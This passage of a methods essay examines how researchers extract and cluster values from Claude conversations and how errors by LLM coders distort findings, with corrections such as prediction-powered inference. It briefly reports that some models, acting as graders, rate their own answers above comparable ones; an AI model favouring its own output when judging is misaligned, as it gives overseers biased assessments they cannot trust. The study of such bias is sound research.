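The next step is to use an embedding model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. The analyst has to decide what to embed. Huang, Durmus and colleagues embedded the labels, which discards the conversation behind each one. For example, the value users expressed most often was "authenticity", and it came up most in tasks involving marketing content, fiction and career materials. Some of these users may have wanted text that sounded genuine, rather than to be true to themselves.

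A different drawback of embedding whole texts is that writing style may affect how they group. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen embedded the full explanations and plotted them, the points grouped more by the model that wrote them than by verdict. They note that length, structure and word choice could account for this. A researcher who ran a clustering algorithm on those points might have mistaken each company's house style for a moral outlook.

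Clustering then groups the points. The common method, k-means, works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a number of groups, k, and the program places k centres at random.
2. It assigns every point to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the average position of its points, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

K-means returns k groups even when the points form a single shapeless cloud. So the number of groups is normally a decision and not a discovery. Huang, Durmus and colleagues asked for four levels with five groups at the top, and set the ratio between one level and the next by a formula:

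ratio = (5 / 3,307)^(1/3) ≈ 0.115

This gives targets of about 380 groups at the second level and 44 at the third. They ended up with 266 and 26.

Merging probably explains the shortfall. In this pipeline, k-means only sorts labels into neighbourhoods. Claude 3.5 Haiku then proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges those that overlap and assigns every label to a parent. The language model and its instructions therefore determine how similar two categories must be to merge. "Patient autonomy" and "learner autonomy" stayed separate at the bottom of the hierarchy, but a stricter merger could have combined them into one value.

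Finally, Haiku named each group based on its contents, and the researchers reviewed every name and rewrote those they found unclear, wordy or wrong. The name affects how readers see a group. For example, calling a group built around safety, boundaries and harm prevention "protective values" gives a different impression than calling it "restrictive values".

The five top groups were practical (31.4% of mentions), epistemic (concerned with knowledge, 22.2%), social (21.4%), protective (13.9%) and personal (11.1%). Huang, Durmus and colleagues stress that the first two make up over half of mentions. That majority depends on how a few values are grouped. Transparency alone accounts for about 4.4% of all mentions, so if it is in one of those two groups, moving it to the social group would lower their combined share from 53.6% to just over 49%.

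Six people checked the extraction on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and approved the values listed for Claude in 79 of them (98.8%). They saw the model's labels before judging them, so this figure has the same weakness as the 0.91 kappa in the Instagram study. The paper also acknowledges that it did not test whether the reviewers agreed with each other. The 98.8% doesn't measure the quality of the grouping. One could check the grouping by giving people a few hundred of the labels and the five group descriptions, and seeing whether they sort the labels the same way.

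### Values that come from the request

In one of the paper's worked examples, a public ChatGPT conversation, a user who sells artificial food asks for shorter product titles, and the chatbot shortens them. The extracting model listed helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence as the chatbot's values, but it listed none when prompted for explicit statements. Three of the four labels are among the most common values in the Claude corpus, and here they describe little more than the chatbot doing what the user asked.

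If a model holds a value in any useful sense, that value would shape its choices across many requests, including requests that conflict with it. Huang, Durmus and colleagues define a value as a consideration that appears to influence a response. They note that if Claude writes a prayer on request, the extractor may list religious devotion even though it isn't clear that Claude "holds" that value. Such cases are likely because the extraction prompt includes an instruction to look for places where the assistant helps users achieve their own values. This instruction may also inflate the finding that Claude repeats a user's value in about 20% of supportive exchanges.

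Cases where Claude resists are better evidence, because the value it expresses is unlikely to have come from the user's request. In the 3.0% of conversations with strong resistance, Claude repeated the user's value only 1.2% of the time and tended to express values such as ethical boundaries. But training Claude to refuse particular topics could produce the same words without any general concern behind them.

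The counts also depend on the topics of conversation. "Healthy boundaries" turns up disproportionately in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of disputed events, so Claude's value profile would change if users asked more about relationships and less about history, even if Claude stayed the same. The paper measures these links with adjusted residuals, which express how far a count departs from the count expected if value and task were unrelated. It treats a larger residual as a stronger association, but residuals also grow with the number of conversations, so a weak link involving a common task can have a larger residual than a strong link involving a rare one.

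The comparison between models shows how misleading the mix of requests can be. Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users far more often than the two Sonnet models, and Huang, Durmus and colleagues write that its more "values-laden" tendencies persist when they control for the task. For strong resistance, their own figures show the reverse in both of the tasks they matched:

| Share of conversations with strong resistance | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet* | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
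|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective conversations | 9.5% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Creative writing | 7.9% | 9.4% | 10.5% |
| Software development | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

*The two task rows use the main sample, which is 91% Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Opus had far more academic and creative writing in its mix, and software requests rarely provoke resistance from any model. The roughly threefold difference in resistance in the first row does not hold for stories or code, though Opus may still resist more on other tasks. The paper's claim holds for strong support in creative writing, where Opus reached 58.7% against 40.2% and 37.2%.

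Giving everyone the same requests removes this problem. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares people's and models' judgments on 1,618 real dilemmas from an advice forum, along with the values in their rationales. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Differences in topic can't explain that gap, but some of it may arise because many different people wrote the human rationales, while a few models wrote the rest. The 81.6% can't be compared with the figure of about 31% for Claude's top ten values in *Values in the Wild*, because a study with finer labels will spread the same text over more values.

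Other researchers have tried to measure the values that guide behaviour more directly. Anthropic reused the 3,307 values to write scenarios in which a model can't easily satisfy two of them at once, and measured how much twelve models disagreed. A model's priorities are easier to infer from what it gives up than from what it mentions when nothing is at stake. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's advice reflects the values it says it should encourage. The model first rates ten basic values for a user's situation, then writes the advice, with and without reasoning beforehand. Both designs test consistency, but showing that a value caused a choice takes the kind of intervention used in hint experiments.

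### The same 3,307 values, regrouped

Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Claude’s values across models and languages*, derived quite different categories from the same list of 3,307 values. Researchers sorted the values by hand into 339 groups, then had a model mark each group as present or absent in 309,815 new conversations, divided equally among three Claude models and 20 languages. They looked for values that tend to occur in the same conversation, rather than values with similar meanings, and found four axes: deference against caution, warmth against rigour, depth against brevity, and candour against execution.

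The four axes are compatible with the five groups, because values with similar meanings need not occur together. Transparency also contributes strongly to both rigour and candour. But the five groups don't establish that Claude has five kinds of values, since another reasonable method yields four dimensions, which together capture only 15% of the variation. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* adds that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, and so could candour and execution, so the ends of these two axes aren't true opposites.

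The follow-up controls for task, topic and the user's values, which makes its comparisons between models fairer than the earlier ones. The differences are small. On the first axis, Opus 4.7 is 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 is 0.14 towards deference. If conversation scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical.

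Anthropic is encouraged that the profiles match what users and staff say about the models. The Decoder points out that this is not an independent check, since the company had already described its models in similar terms and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the labelling. The study also can't test the original extraction, because it used the inductively derived 2025 list as a fixed codebook. A kind of value that first appeared in 2026 would therefore have had no label.

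### Testing whether categories are stable

The cheapest check is to run the grouping again with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. K-means starts from random centres, and the assignment step in *Values in the Wild* also uses random sampling, so two runs can differ. The adjusted Rand index measures how similar two groupings are. It looks at every pair of items and corrects for chance, much as kappa does:

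index = (pairs together in both runs − expected) / (maximum − expected)

The expected number of pairs grouped together in both runs is the product of the two runs' counts of grouped pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. The maximum is the average of the two counts. Suppose one run sorts six values into {honesty, accuracy, transparency} and {kindness, warmth, safety}, and a second run moves transparency to the other group. The first run groups 6 of the 15 pairs together, the second groups 7, and 4 pairs are together in both. The expected number is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 and the maximum is 6.5, so the index is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. An index of 1 would mean identical groupings, and 0 would mean no more similarity than chance. If twenty runs agree poorly, the analyst should report only the groups that recur across runs.

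A second check is to repeat the extraction with another company's model. Huang, Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in Claude's replies but say it may also understand them better. The other model would word its labels differently, perhaps writing "truthfulness" where Claude writes "honesty", so comparing the two lists directly would exaggerate the disagreement. Clustering both lists together is better. A cluster whose labels nearly all come from one model probably reflects that model's habits.

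Outsiders can't do this on the original conversations, which are private. They could run the published prompts on public ChatGPT logs, but that would test the method and not the findings about Claude. Access may be widening a little. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

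The third check is to build the categories on half of the corpus, freeze them, and apply them to the other half, with an "other" category for whatever doesn't fit. Random halves are too easy a test for common values. Each half would contain about 154,000 conversations, so the rate for helpfulness would have a margin of error of 0.2 points, and the halves would match even if the label were just a quirk of the extractor. Rare values are a harder test, because three quarters of the 3,307 values each occur in less than 0.04% of conversations, or at most about 123 conversations across both halves.

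Splitting the data by week, task or model requires categories that mean the same thing in each subset. *Values in the Wild* contains two unintended tests of this. In samples from different weeks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet shared eight of their ten most common values, which suggests that the common labels are fairly stable, though the extraction method was the same. The task categories were less consistent. Clustering three samples separately produced three differently worded categories for creative writing, including "structured creative fiction" and "creative writing and storytelling", and the researchers had to match them by judgment. If the categories also have different boundaries, some of the differences between models in the table above could come from the clustering.

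Researchers can also test explanations of moral verdicts by varying the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) places unrelated text before dilemmas from the same Reddit forum and asks for a verdict. Asking for an explanation as well would show whether the themes stay the same. If the unrelated text raised the share of explanations that appeal to harm, that share would partly measure the prompt's effect.

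## How errors by LLM coders change research findings

Even when the categories are stable, an LLM coder will misclassify some texts. Studies usually report how often, as an accuracy or a kappa, but readers mainly need to know whether human coding would have changed the conclusion.

In 2025, a group of researchers tested this by having 18 language models redo 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. The models produced 13 million labels. The researchers split each set of texts into two groups, for example by the author's sex or by whether a text contained a certain keyword, and asked whether a category was more common in one group. Repeating this with different splits gave 2,361 hypotheses. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on a model's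 labels, and compared the results at the usual 5% significance level.

### Four kinds of error

Suppose the hypothesis is that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic sentences than Labour ones. The researchers treated the human labels as the truth and counted four errors:

- *False positive*: the model's labels show a significant difference and the human labels don't.
- *False negative*: the human labels show a significant difference and the model's labels don't.
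- *Wrong sign*: both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions.
- *Wrong size*: both show a difference in the same direction, but of different sizes. The abstract calls this an exaggerated effect, though the measure also counts effects that come out too small.

They combined the first three into an overall error rate:

overall rate = (false positive rate + false negative rate + wrong sign rate) / 2

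The division by two is there because the false positive rate covers hypotheses without a real difference, and the other two rates cover hypotheses with one. The formula gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight. The paper's first version reports these rates for each model, including the following four:

| Model | Overall | False positive | False negative | Wrong sign | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
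| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% |

The larger models missed fewer real differences than the smaller ones but produced about as many false ones. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was within 10% of the estimate from human labels only 2.7% of the time. All 18 models are now far behind the frontier, so error rates may be lower with today's models.

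The probability that a significant finding is wrong differs from the overall rate because it also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. If 50 of 100 hypotheses are true, the rates for GPT-4o imply about 47 significant results, 15 of them wrong. If only 10 are true, they imply about 30 significant results, 24 of them wrong. A researcher who searches a corpus of rationales for any difference between models is probably closer to the second case.

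### What predicted the errors

The factors the researchers examined as possible warning signs explain only 15% of the variation in errors. Whether a real difference existed accounts for more than half of that 15%, since false negatives were more common than false positives. The task accounts for about a fifth of it, and closeness to the significance threshold for a tenth. When the human labels gave a p-value near 0.05, the risk of a false positive approached 70%.

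The coder's accuracy, measured by the F1 score, accounts for only 8% of the explained part. In one task, models read essays that eleven-year-olds wrote in 1969 about the lives they imagined having at 25, and coded whether each child mentioned being a housewife. Some combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 score of 0.93 and still gave the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. There were only 489 essays, so a few dozen wrong codes could easily make a difference significant or hide one.

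High agreement among the human coders did not predict fewer errors either. This is limited evidence, because for many tasks the researchers had kept only texts on which the human coders agreed. Average alpha was therefore 0.91, which left little variation in agreement to test.

Prompt wording explains less than 1% of the explained variation on average, but it gives a researcher many chances to get a desired result. For 94% of hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive. Using only the seven strongest models lowered this to 70%. A researcher who rewrites a prompt until the results "make sense" is choosing among conclusions, even without meaning to mislead anyone. Reporting the results from every prompt tried would expose the problem. A stricter proposal is to register the analysis in advance and run it on the first suitable model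 released afterwards, since nobody can have tuned a prompt for that model.

### How solid is the 31%?

The error count is somewhat strict. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, that counts as an error, even though the two estimates may be almost identical. The paper's second version keeps the headline range of 31% to 50% but also tests whether the model's estimates differ significantly from the human ones. They did in 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model. In the rest, chance could explain the gap. The estimates also differed significantly in 21% to 28% of the correct conclusions, a problem the error count misses.

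Another check in the second version allows for some differences in the human labels being due to chance. This raised GPT-4o's false positive rate from 19.7% to 31.3% and lowered its rate of missed differences. The 19.7% is well below the 26% in the first version, so any single rate is best treated as approximate. The second version is also more favourable to statistical correction.

The researchers did not measure how often labels from a second team of people would have changed the conclusions, which is the larger gap in the evidence. Some of the human labels were also questionable as a standard. Several tasks used labels from crowdworkers, and in the joke task, a joke counted as funny if it had more than 200 upvotes.

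### Agreeing with people as well as people agree with each other

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compares models with a panel of people, but it measures agreement on individual texts, not on conclusions. Its three authors, PhD students trained in political science, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published studies and drew 100 texts for each question. They and 13 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then coded the texts separately from the same codebooks. The three people did no practice coding and did not discuss difficult cases, so that they, like the models, had only the written rules to guide them.

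| Average alpha | Among the three people | Between people and models, excluding Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models did about as well as the human coders, who often disagreed with each other. The human coders' alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, and only three of the 14 tasks passed the usual minimum of 0.667. The paper acknowledges that trained coders would probably have agreed more.

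Models also disagreed with people largely on the texts where people disagreed with each other. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, models matched a given person's code 89% of the time when the other two people agreed with each other and 66% when those two disagreed. The paper concludes that a mismatch between a model and a person often reflects an unclear text or rule. In an experiment that supports this, the three people rewrote the codebook for a task about an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and alpha between them and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the more detailed rules, so a better codebook may not help weak models.

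Some texts remain ambiguous under any codebook. For these, the paper proposes reporting a range. Suppose 250 of 1,000 rationales clearly contain a threat and another 100 could be read either way. Counting all the ambiguous ones as "no" gives 25%, and counting them all as "yes" gives 35%. If another model's range is 30% to 40%, the data don't show which model makes more threats. The range accounts for ambiguity but assumes the coder is right about the clear texts.

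### Can both results be true?

The difference between the two studies does not seem to come from newer models, since three models appear in both. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 27B all fell within the ranges in the table above, but led to wrong conclusions 33% to 37% of the time in the 2025 replication. The comparison isn't exact, because the texts differed, and the replication limited replies to 20 tokens while the other study's prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Still, the replication's second version reported a similar result within its own data. On five tasks, it tested whether a model could replace an individual human coder, and passing that test did not guarantee correct conclusions.

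The results are compatible because agreement depends on how many mistakes a coder makes, whereas a comparison between groups also depends on how those mistakes are distributed across the groups.

If the coder is equally likely to make each kind of mistake in both groups, the mistakes shrink the difference between them:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the coder finds, and specificity is the share of other texts that it leaves out. If both are 90%, a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 8. Such a coder will miss some real differences and underestimate others, but it will not systematically create false ones.

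A coder whose mistakes depend on writing style can find a difference between models where none exists. Suppose two models each write 1,000 rationales, and 200 from each express concern for other people. Model A writes warmly and often uses polite phrases such as "I want to be fair to everyone", which the coder mistakes for concern. Model B writes tersely, and the coder misses remarks such as "defecting hurts them".

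| Per 1,000 rationales | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Really express concern | 200 | 200 |
| Cases the coder misses | 10 | 90 |
| Cases the coder wrongly adds | 90 | 10 |
| Cases counted | 280 | 120 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The coder reports concern in 28% of A's rationales and 12% of B's, although the true rate is 20% for both. The usual checks would not reveal this error, because across all 2,000 rationales the coder is 90% accurate, finds the correct overall rate of 20%, and has a kappa of 0.69 with the truth. Checking more texts in a pooled sample would only confirm those figures. A larger corpus would make the false 16-point difference look more certain by narrowing its margin of error. To detect the error, the analyst has to count missed and wrongly added cases separately for each model.

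The replication suggests that this happens with real texts. Mistakes unrelated to the groups would rarely produce false positives for a quarter of the hypotheses, even allowing for the borderline cases. Nearly all the disagreements between the two coders of the Prisoner's Dilemma rationales went in one direction, which also suggests that LLM coders' mistakes can be systematic.

### Two coders with the same mistake

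A common safeguard is to add a second LLM coder and trust the codes on which both agree. This works well if the coders make mistakes independently, because two coders that are each wrong about 10% of texts would then both be wrong about only 1%. But language models learn from much of the same text, and some developers train models partly on the output of others. The coders can therefore interpret a word the same way, and an ambiguous codebook may lead them to the same reading.

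A model learns a meaning of "toxic" in training, which may not match the researcher's definition and may lean towards the majority's interpretation. Caltech describes research on this problem with nine models and five datasets about toxic language, where each dataset has its own definition of what counts as toxic, hateful or offensive. If several models have learned the same everyday meaning, they could all apply it instead of the codebook's and agree on the wrong code.

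The replication's data allow a rough test of whether errors cluster. For 69.7% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one of the seven strongest models gave a false positive under some prompt. For 61.1%, at least two did so under the same prompt. So in nearly nine out of ten cases where a researcher could have found one false positive, they could have confirmed it with a second model.

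The models' errors were far from independent. About 30% of the hypotheses produced no false positive from any of the seven models, while most of the others produced false positives from several. If each combination of model and prompt had gone wrong independently at the average rate, hardly any hypothesis would have been free of errors, and two models would have agreed on a false positive for over 90% of them. Some of this clustering will come from borderline hypotheses, where almost any change in the labels can change the result, and not only from models misreading texts in the same way.

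*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports a measure of disagreement among the 13 models. It implies that, on texts that divided the three people, two randomly chosen models still gave the same code about 73% of the time. Agreement between LLM coders is therefore weak evidence that a text has only one reasonable reading. The paper recommends that people review the texts on which models disagree. This is an efficient way to find ambiguous texts, but it misses any mistake that every model makes. The paper also recommends coding a small random sample by hand first, which could catch the most common shared mistakes.

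### Coding text from the same family

As with the Prisoner's Dilemma rationales, the coder may also belong to the same family as the model that wrote the text. Some models, as graders, rate their own answers above comparable ones from other models. A Claude coder could plausibly find too much "honesty" in Claude's rationales, or too much of anything else that carries praise, and perhaps miss codes that carry blame. The grading results do not show this, because grading quality is a different task from applying a codebook.

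A crossed design can measure the effect. Two models each code both models' rationales, as in this invented example about the share that contain strategic reasoning:

| | A's rationales | B's rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Coded by A | 80% | 60% |
| Coded by B | 70% | 62% |

Coder A finds 10 points more than coder B in A's rationales, but 2 points less in B's. The difference between those gaps is 12 points. Subtracting removes any real difference between the two sets of texts and any general tendency of one coder to code yes more often, leaving the total by which the two coders favour their own texts. This total doesn't show which coder is right, so people would have to code some of the same rationales without knowing which model wrote them to find out.

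Such a check would be especially useful where the reported differences are small, as in Anthropic's follow-up on Claude's values. Sonnet 4.6 coded the replies in that study, including its own, and a slight tendency to code its own differently could account for a good part of the differences.

### From tweets to rationales

Nearly all of this evidence comes from text written by people. The replication covered tweets, news articles, manifestos, survey answers and similar material, and the equivalence results come from human-written political texts such as speeches. The one clear exception among the replication's 37 tasks was checking facts in biographies written by language models. This task had one of the highest error rates, around 60% for most models. But checking a fact requires knowledge that isn't in the text, so this result is weak evidence of how well models code reasons.

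Rationales may be easier to code than tweets. They tend to be explicit and grammatical, they rarely depend on sarcasm or current events, and the coder can see the prompt that produced them. If much of the disagreement among coders comes from ambiguous texts, coders should disagree less about clear rationales. But reasoning traces also contain reasons that the model considered and then rejected, and a coder may count these by mistake.

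Comparing models is also riskier than making the comparisons in the replication. There, the groups were often defined by something like the author's sex or a keyword, which may be only loosely related to style. When researchers compare models, all the texts in a group come from one model, with its own typical length, tone and recurring phrases. If the coder tends to misread one of these features, its errors appear as a difference between the models.

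A model may use the same sentence in thousands of rationales, so an LLM coder that misreads that sentence can get thousands of texts wrong. The same error would affect fewer texts written by different people, because they phrase an idea in many ways. If 15% of a model's rationales contain a phrase such as "considering the long-term implications", and the coder wrongly takes it as a reference to the length of the game, the model's measured rate of such references can rise by up to 15 percentage points. Repetition also makes these mistakes fairly easy to find, since the analyst can list each model's most frequent phrases and check how the coder treats them.

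## Correcting estimates with a random human-coded sample

Having an LLM code more rationales doesn't remove its systematic mistakes, but a researcher can correct the LLM's estimate of how often a code applies without finding every mistake. People code a small random sample of the corpus, and the researcher compares their codes with the LLM's to estimate its average error, then subtracts that error from the LLM's overall rate. Economists have long corrected unreliable survey answers in a similar way. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) explain in *Large Language Models* when research using language models needs such a correction.

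### Prediction and estimation

Ludwig and colleagues distinguish two uses of a language model. In a *prediction* problem, the researcher uses a text to forecast something outside it, such as whether a bill will pass or which move a player will make after writing a rationale. In an *estimation* problem, the researcher measures something in the text and relates it to other variables, for example by counting how often two models' rationales mention the time horizon.

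Valid conclusions about prediction require "no training leakage", meaning that the model gains no advantage from having seen the test texts in training. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016, and it completed 344 of them word for word. Some may have been easy to guess because such descriptions are formulaic, but others were long and specific. Telling the model to ignore anything after the bill's date only reduced the number to 330. A model that can reproduce a bill's description may also have learned the bill's outcome in training.

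They also point out that GPT-4o correctly predicted the outcome in the House for 91.2% of the bills. Only 7.4% of the bills passed, so predicting failure every time would have been more accurate, at 92.6%.

For estimation, LLM codes can replace human ones in any analysis only if they match, text by text, the codes the researcher would have produced with unlimited time. No current model meets this standard, so Ludwig and colleagues conclude that researchers have to collect a human-coded reference sample.

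### Subtracting the average error

With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the basic correction is:

corrected rate = LLM coder's rate in the whole corpus + average of (human code − LLM code) in the reference sample

Suppose an LLM coder reads 30,000 rationales and finds a threat in 40% of them. People then code 600 randomly chosen rationales without seeing the LLM's codes:

| Share of the 600 rationales | LLM: yes | LLM: no | Total |
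|---|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 29% | 4% | 33% |
| Human: no | 12% | 55% | 67% |
| Total | 41% | 59% | 100% |

Only the LLM coder marks yes in 12% of cases, and only the human does in 4%, so the average difference is −8 points. Adding this to the LLM coder's 40% rate in the whole corpus gives a corrected rate of 32%. The human codes alone give 33%. The estimates differ because the LLM coder's rate is slightly higher in the sample (41%) than in the whole corpus, which suggests that the sample happens to contain slightly too many threats.

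The margin of error depends on how much the differences vary. They are −1 for 12% of rationales, +1 for 4% and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.154. This gives:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.154 / 600) = 3.1 points

The margin of error rises to 3.2 points if the 30,000 rationales count as a sample of what the model might have written. The human codes alone have a margin of 1.96 × √(0.33 × 0.67 / 600) = 3.8 points. To get that down to 3.2, people would have to code about 840 rationales instead of 600, so the LLM coder's 30,000 codes add only as much precision as about 240 more human codes.

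The gain is modest because the LLM coder disagrees with people on 16% of rationales, and 600 comparisons give only a rough estimate of the net effect of those disagreements. If it disagreed on 4% (3% in one direction and 1% in the other), the margin would fall to 1.7 points, about what 3,000 human codes alone would give. If it disagreed on 24% (15% and 9%), the margin would be 3.9 points, slightly wider than with the 600 human codes alone.

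Replacing the LLM's codes with human ones wherever both exist, instead of using the formula, would move the estimate only from 40% to 39.8%, because it changes only 2% of the corpus.

### Trusting the LLM coder less

The formula above is the simplest case of *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It gives valid margins of error for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients without any assumptions about how good the model's predictions are, though better predictions make the margins smaller. The follow-up *PPI++* (2023) addresses the problem that poor predictions can make the result less precise than human codes alone. The new method adapts to the quality of the predictions by giving them a weight, w:

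corrected rate = w × LLM rate in the corpus + average of (human code − w × LLM code) in the reference sample

A weight of 1 gives the basic correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the LLM coder. The best weight for the table above is about 0.64. That weight gives an estimate of 32.4% and reduces the margin from 3.2 to 2.8 points without extra coding.

*Design-based supervised learning*, from Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, reaches much the same result in another way. It first uses the reference sample to learn how likely a person is to say yes, given the LLM's code. In the example, that is 29/41 = 71% when the LLM says yes and 4/59 = 7% when it says no. Every rationale gets the matching prediction, 0.71 or 0.07. For the rationales that people have coded, the method then adds a correction:

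adjusted code = prediction + (human code − prediction) / probability of selection

The probability of selection is 600/30,000, or 2%. If the LLM codes a rationale as yes and the human codes it as no, the adjusted code is 0.71 − 0.71/0.02, or about −35. That value is meaningless for a single rationale, but this rationale represents 50 in the corpus, and the adjusted codes for all 30,000 again average about 32.4%. The predictions can also use other information, such as a rationale's length or the model that wrote it. The method learns each prediction from other parts of the sample so that a rationale's human code doesn't influence the prediction for that rationale.

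Egami and colleagues tested this on sets of about 500 texts with 100 human codes each. In a misinformation task, the LLM coder was 78% accurate and its uncorrected rate was off by 9 points. The correction removed almost all of this bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human codes alone. In a toxicity task, the LLM coder was only 57% accurate and its uncorrected rate was off by 35 points. The correction removed that bias too, but its typical error was 4.9 points, hardly better than using the human codes alone.

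### Comparing models and fitting regressions

In the earlier example, the coder misled by writing style reported concern in 28% of model A's rationales and 12% of model B's, although the true rate was 20% for both. Its average error over the pooled rationales is zero, so a single correction would leave both rates unchanged. The researcher has to correct each model's rate separately, subtracting 8 points from A's and adding 8 to B's.

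Ludwig and colleagues extend this to regression, which relates the codes to one or more variables:

corrected coefficient = coefficient from the LLM codes − coefficient from a regression of the errors (LLM code − human code) on the same variables

When the only variable is which model wrote the rationale, the coefficient is the difference between the two models' rates. The LLM codes give a difference of 16 points, but their errors also differ by 16 points between the models, so the corrected difference is zero. The same subtraction works with several variables at once, such as model, round number and probability of the match ending.

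The correction is more complicated when the code is used to explain something else, as when Payne and Alloui-Cros asked whether players cooperate more after mentioning the horizon. Misread rationales then end up in the wrong group, which tends to make the two groups look more alike. The researcher has to correct the estimates of how the code relates to the move and how much the code varies. Ludwig and colleagues give a formula for this, whereas the original version of design-based supervised learning covers only codes used as the outcome.

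To test the regression correction, they used congressional bills whose topics people had already coded. They drew 5,000 bills, had a model code the topics, revealed the human codes for 250, and checked whether the 95% confidence interval contained the coefficient calculated from human codes for all 10,000 bills. They did this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, explanatory variable, model and prompt. The table shows how often the interval contained the right value in the median combination, and the level that the worst 5% of combinations fell below:

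| LLM coder | Uncorrected, median | Uncorrected, worst 5% below | Corrected, median | Corrected, worst 5% below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 38% | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 64% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91% | 59% | 93% | 90% |
| GPT-5 nano | 78% | 39% | 93% | 91% |

In the median case, GPT-4o's uncorrected codes did almost as well as the corrected ones. But a researcher without human codes can't tell whether an analysis is typical or one of those where the interval is wrong a third of the time. The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the 250 human codes alone in every combination. This is a favourable test, though, because the topic of a bill is probably easier to code than the reasoning in a rationale, and the people who coded the bills had trained for a full academic quarter.

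### Fewer false findings, more missed ones

The evidence from a wider range of tasks is less encouraging. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), the replication of 37 coding tasks that found such high error rates without correction, also tested 21 ways of using human codes to reduce those errors. Overwriting LLM codes with human ones left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%, while using only 100 human codes and no LLM codes lowered it to around 10%. Design-based supervised learning also reduced it a great deal, and a related method, confidence-driven inference, lowered it to the intended 5%.

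However, the corrected analyses missed many more real differences, at a rate up to 60 percentage points higher than with overwriting. On average, using 1,000 human codes alone was the best strategy, and it led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time.

Much of the rise in missed differences is expected with small samples. If people code 50 rationales from each of two models and the coded feature appears in around 30% of them, the margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points, and adding labels from a moderately accurate LLM coder narrows it only a little. The uncorrected analyses found more real differences partly because they reported more differences overall, including false ones.

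Baumann and colleagues found that human codes alone did better than corrected estimates, while Ludwig and colleagues found the opposite. One likely reason is that Baumann and colleagues limited each set of texts to about 10,000, so 1,000 human codes covered at least a tenth of the texts and sometimes more than half. In Ludwig and colleagues' study, corrected estimates were clearly better when people had coded up to 10% of the bills, but barely better at 25%. Baumann and colleagues' LLM coders were also very inaccurate on some of the 37 tasks. A corpus of 30,000 rationales with 600 human codes is closer in size to the set of bills, but the gain from correction still depends on the LLM coder's accuracy.

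### Choosing the reference sample

The size of the reference sample should depend on the margin the conclusion needs. For the basic correction, the approximate number of human codes is:

n = variance of the differences × (1.96 / margin)²

Coding 100 or so rationales first gives a rough idea of the variance. With a true rate of about 33%, as in the example, the numbers are:

| Desired margin | Human codes alone | LLM coder disagrees on 16% | LLM coder disagrees on 4% |
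|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 340 | 240 | 60 |
| 3 points | 940 | 660 | 170 |
| 2 points | 2,120 | 1,480 | 380 |

To get the same margin on the difference between two models, people need to code about twice as many rationales from each. The smallest number in the table, 60, is also too low, because 60 rationales would contain only two or three disagreements, which isn't enough to estimate the error reliably.

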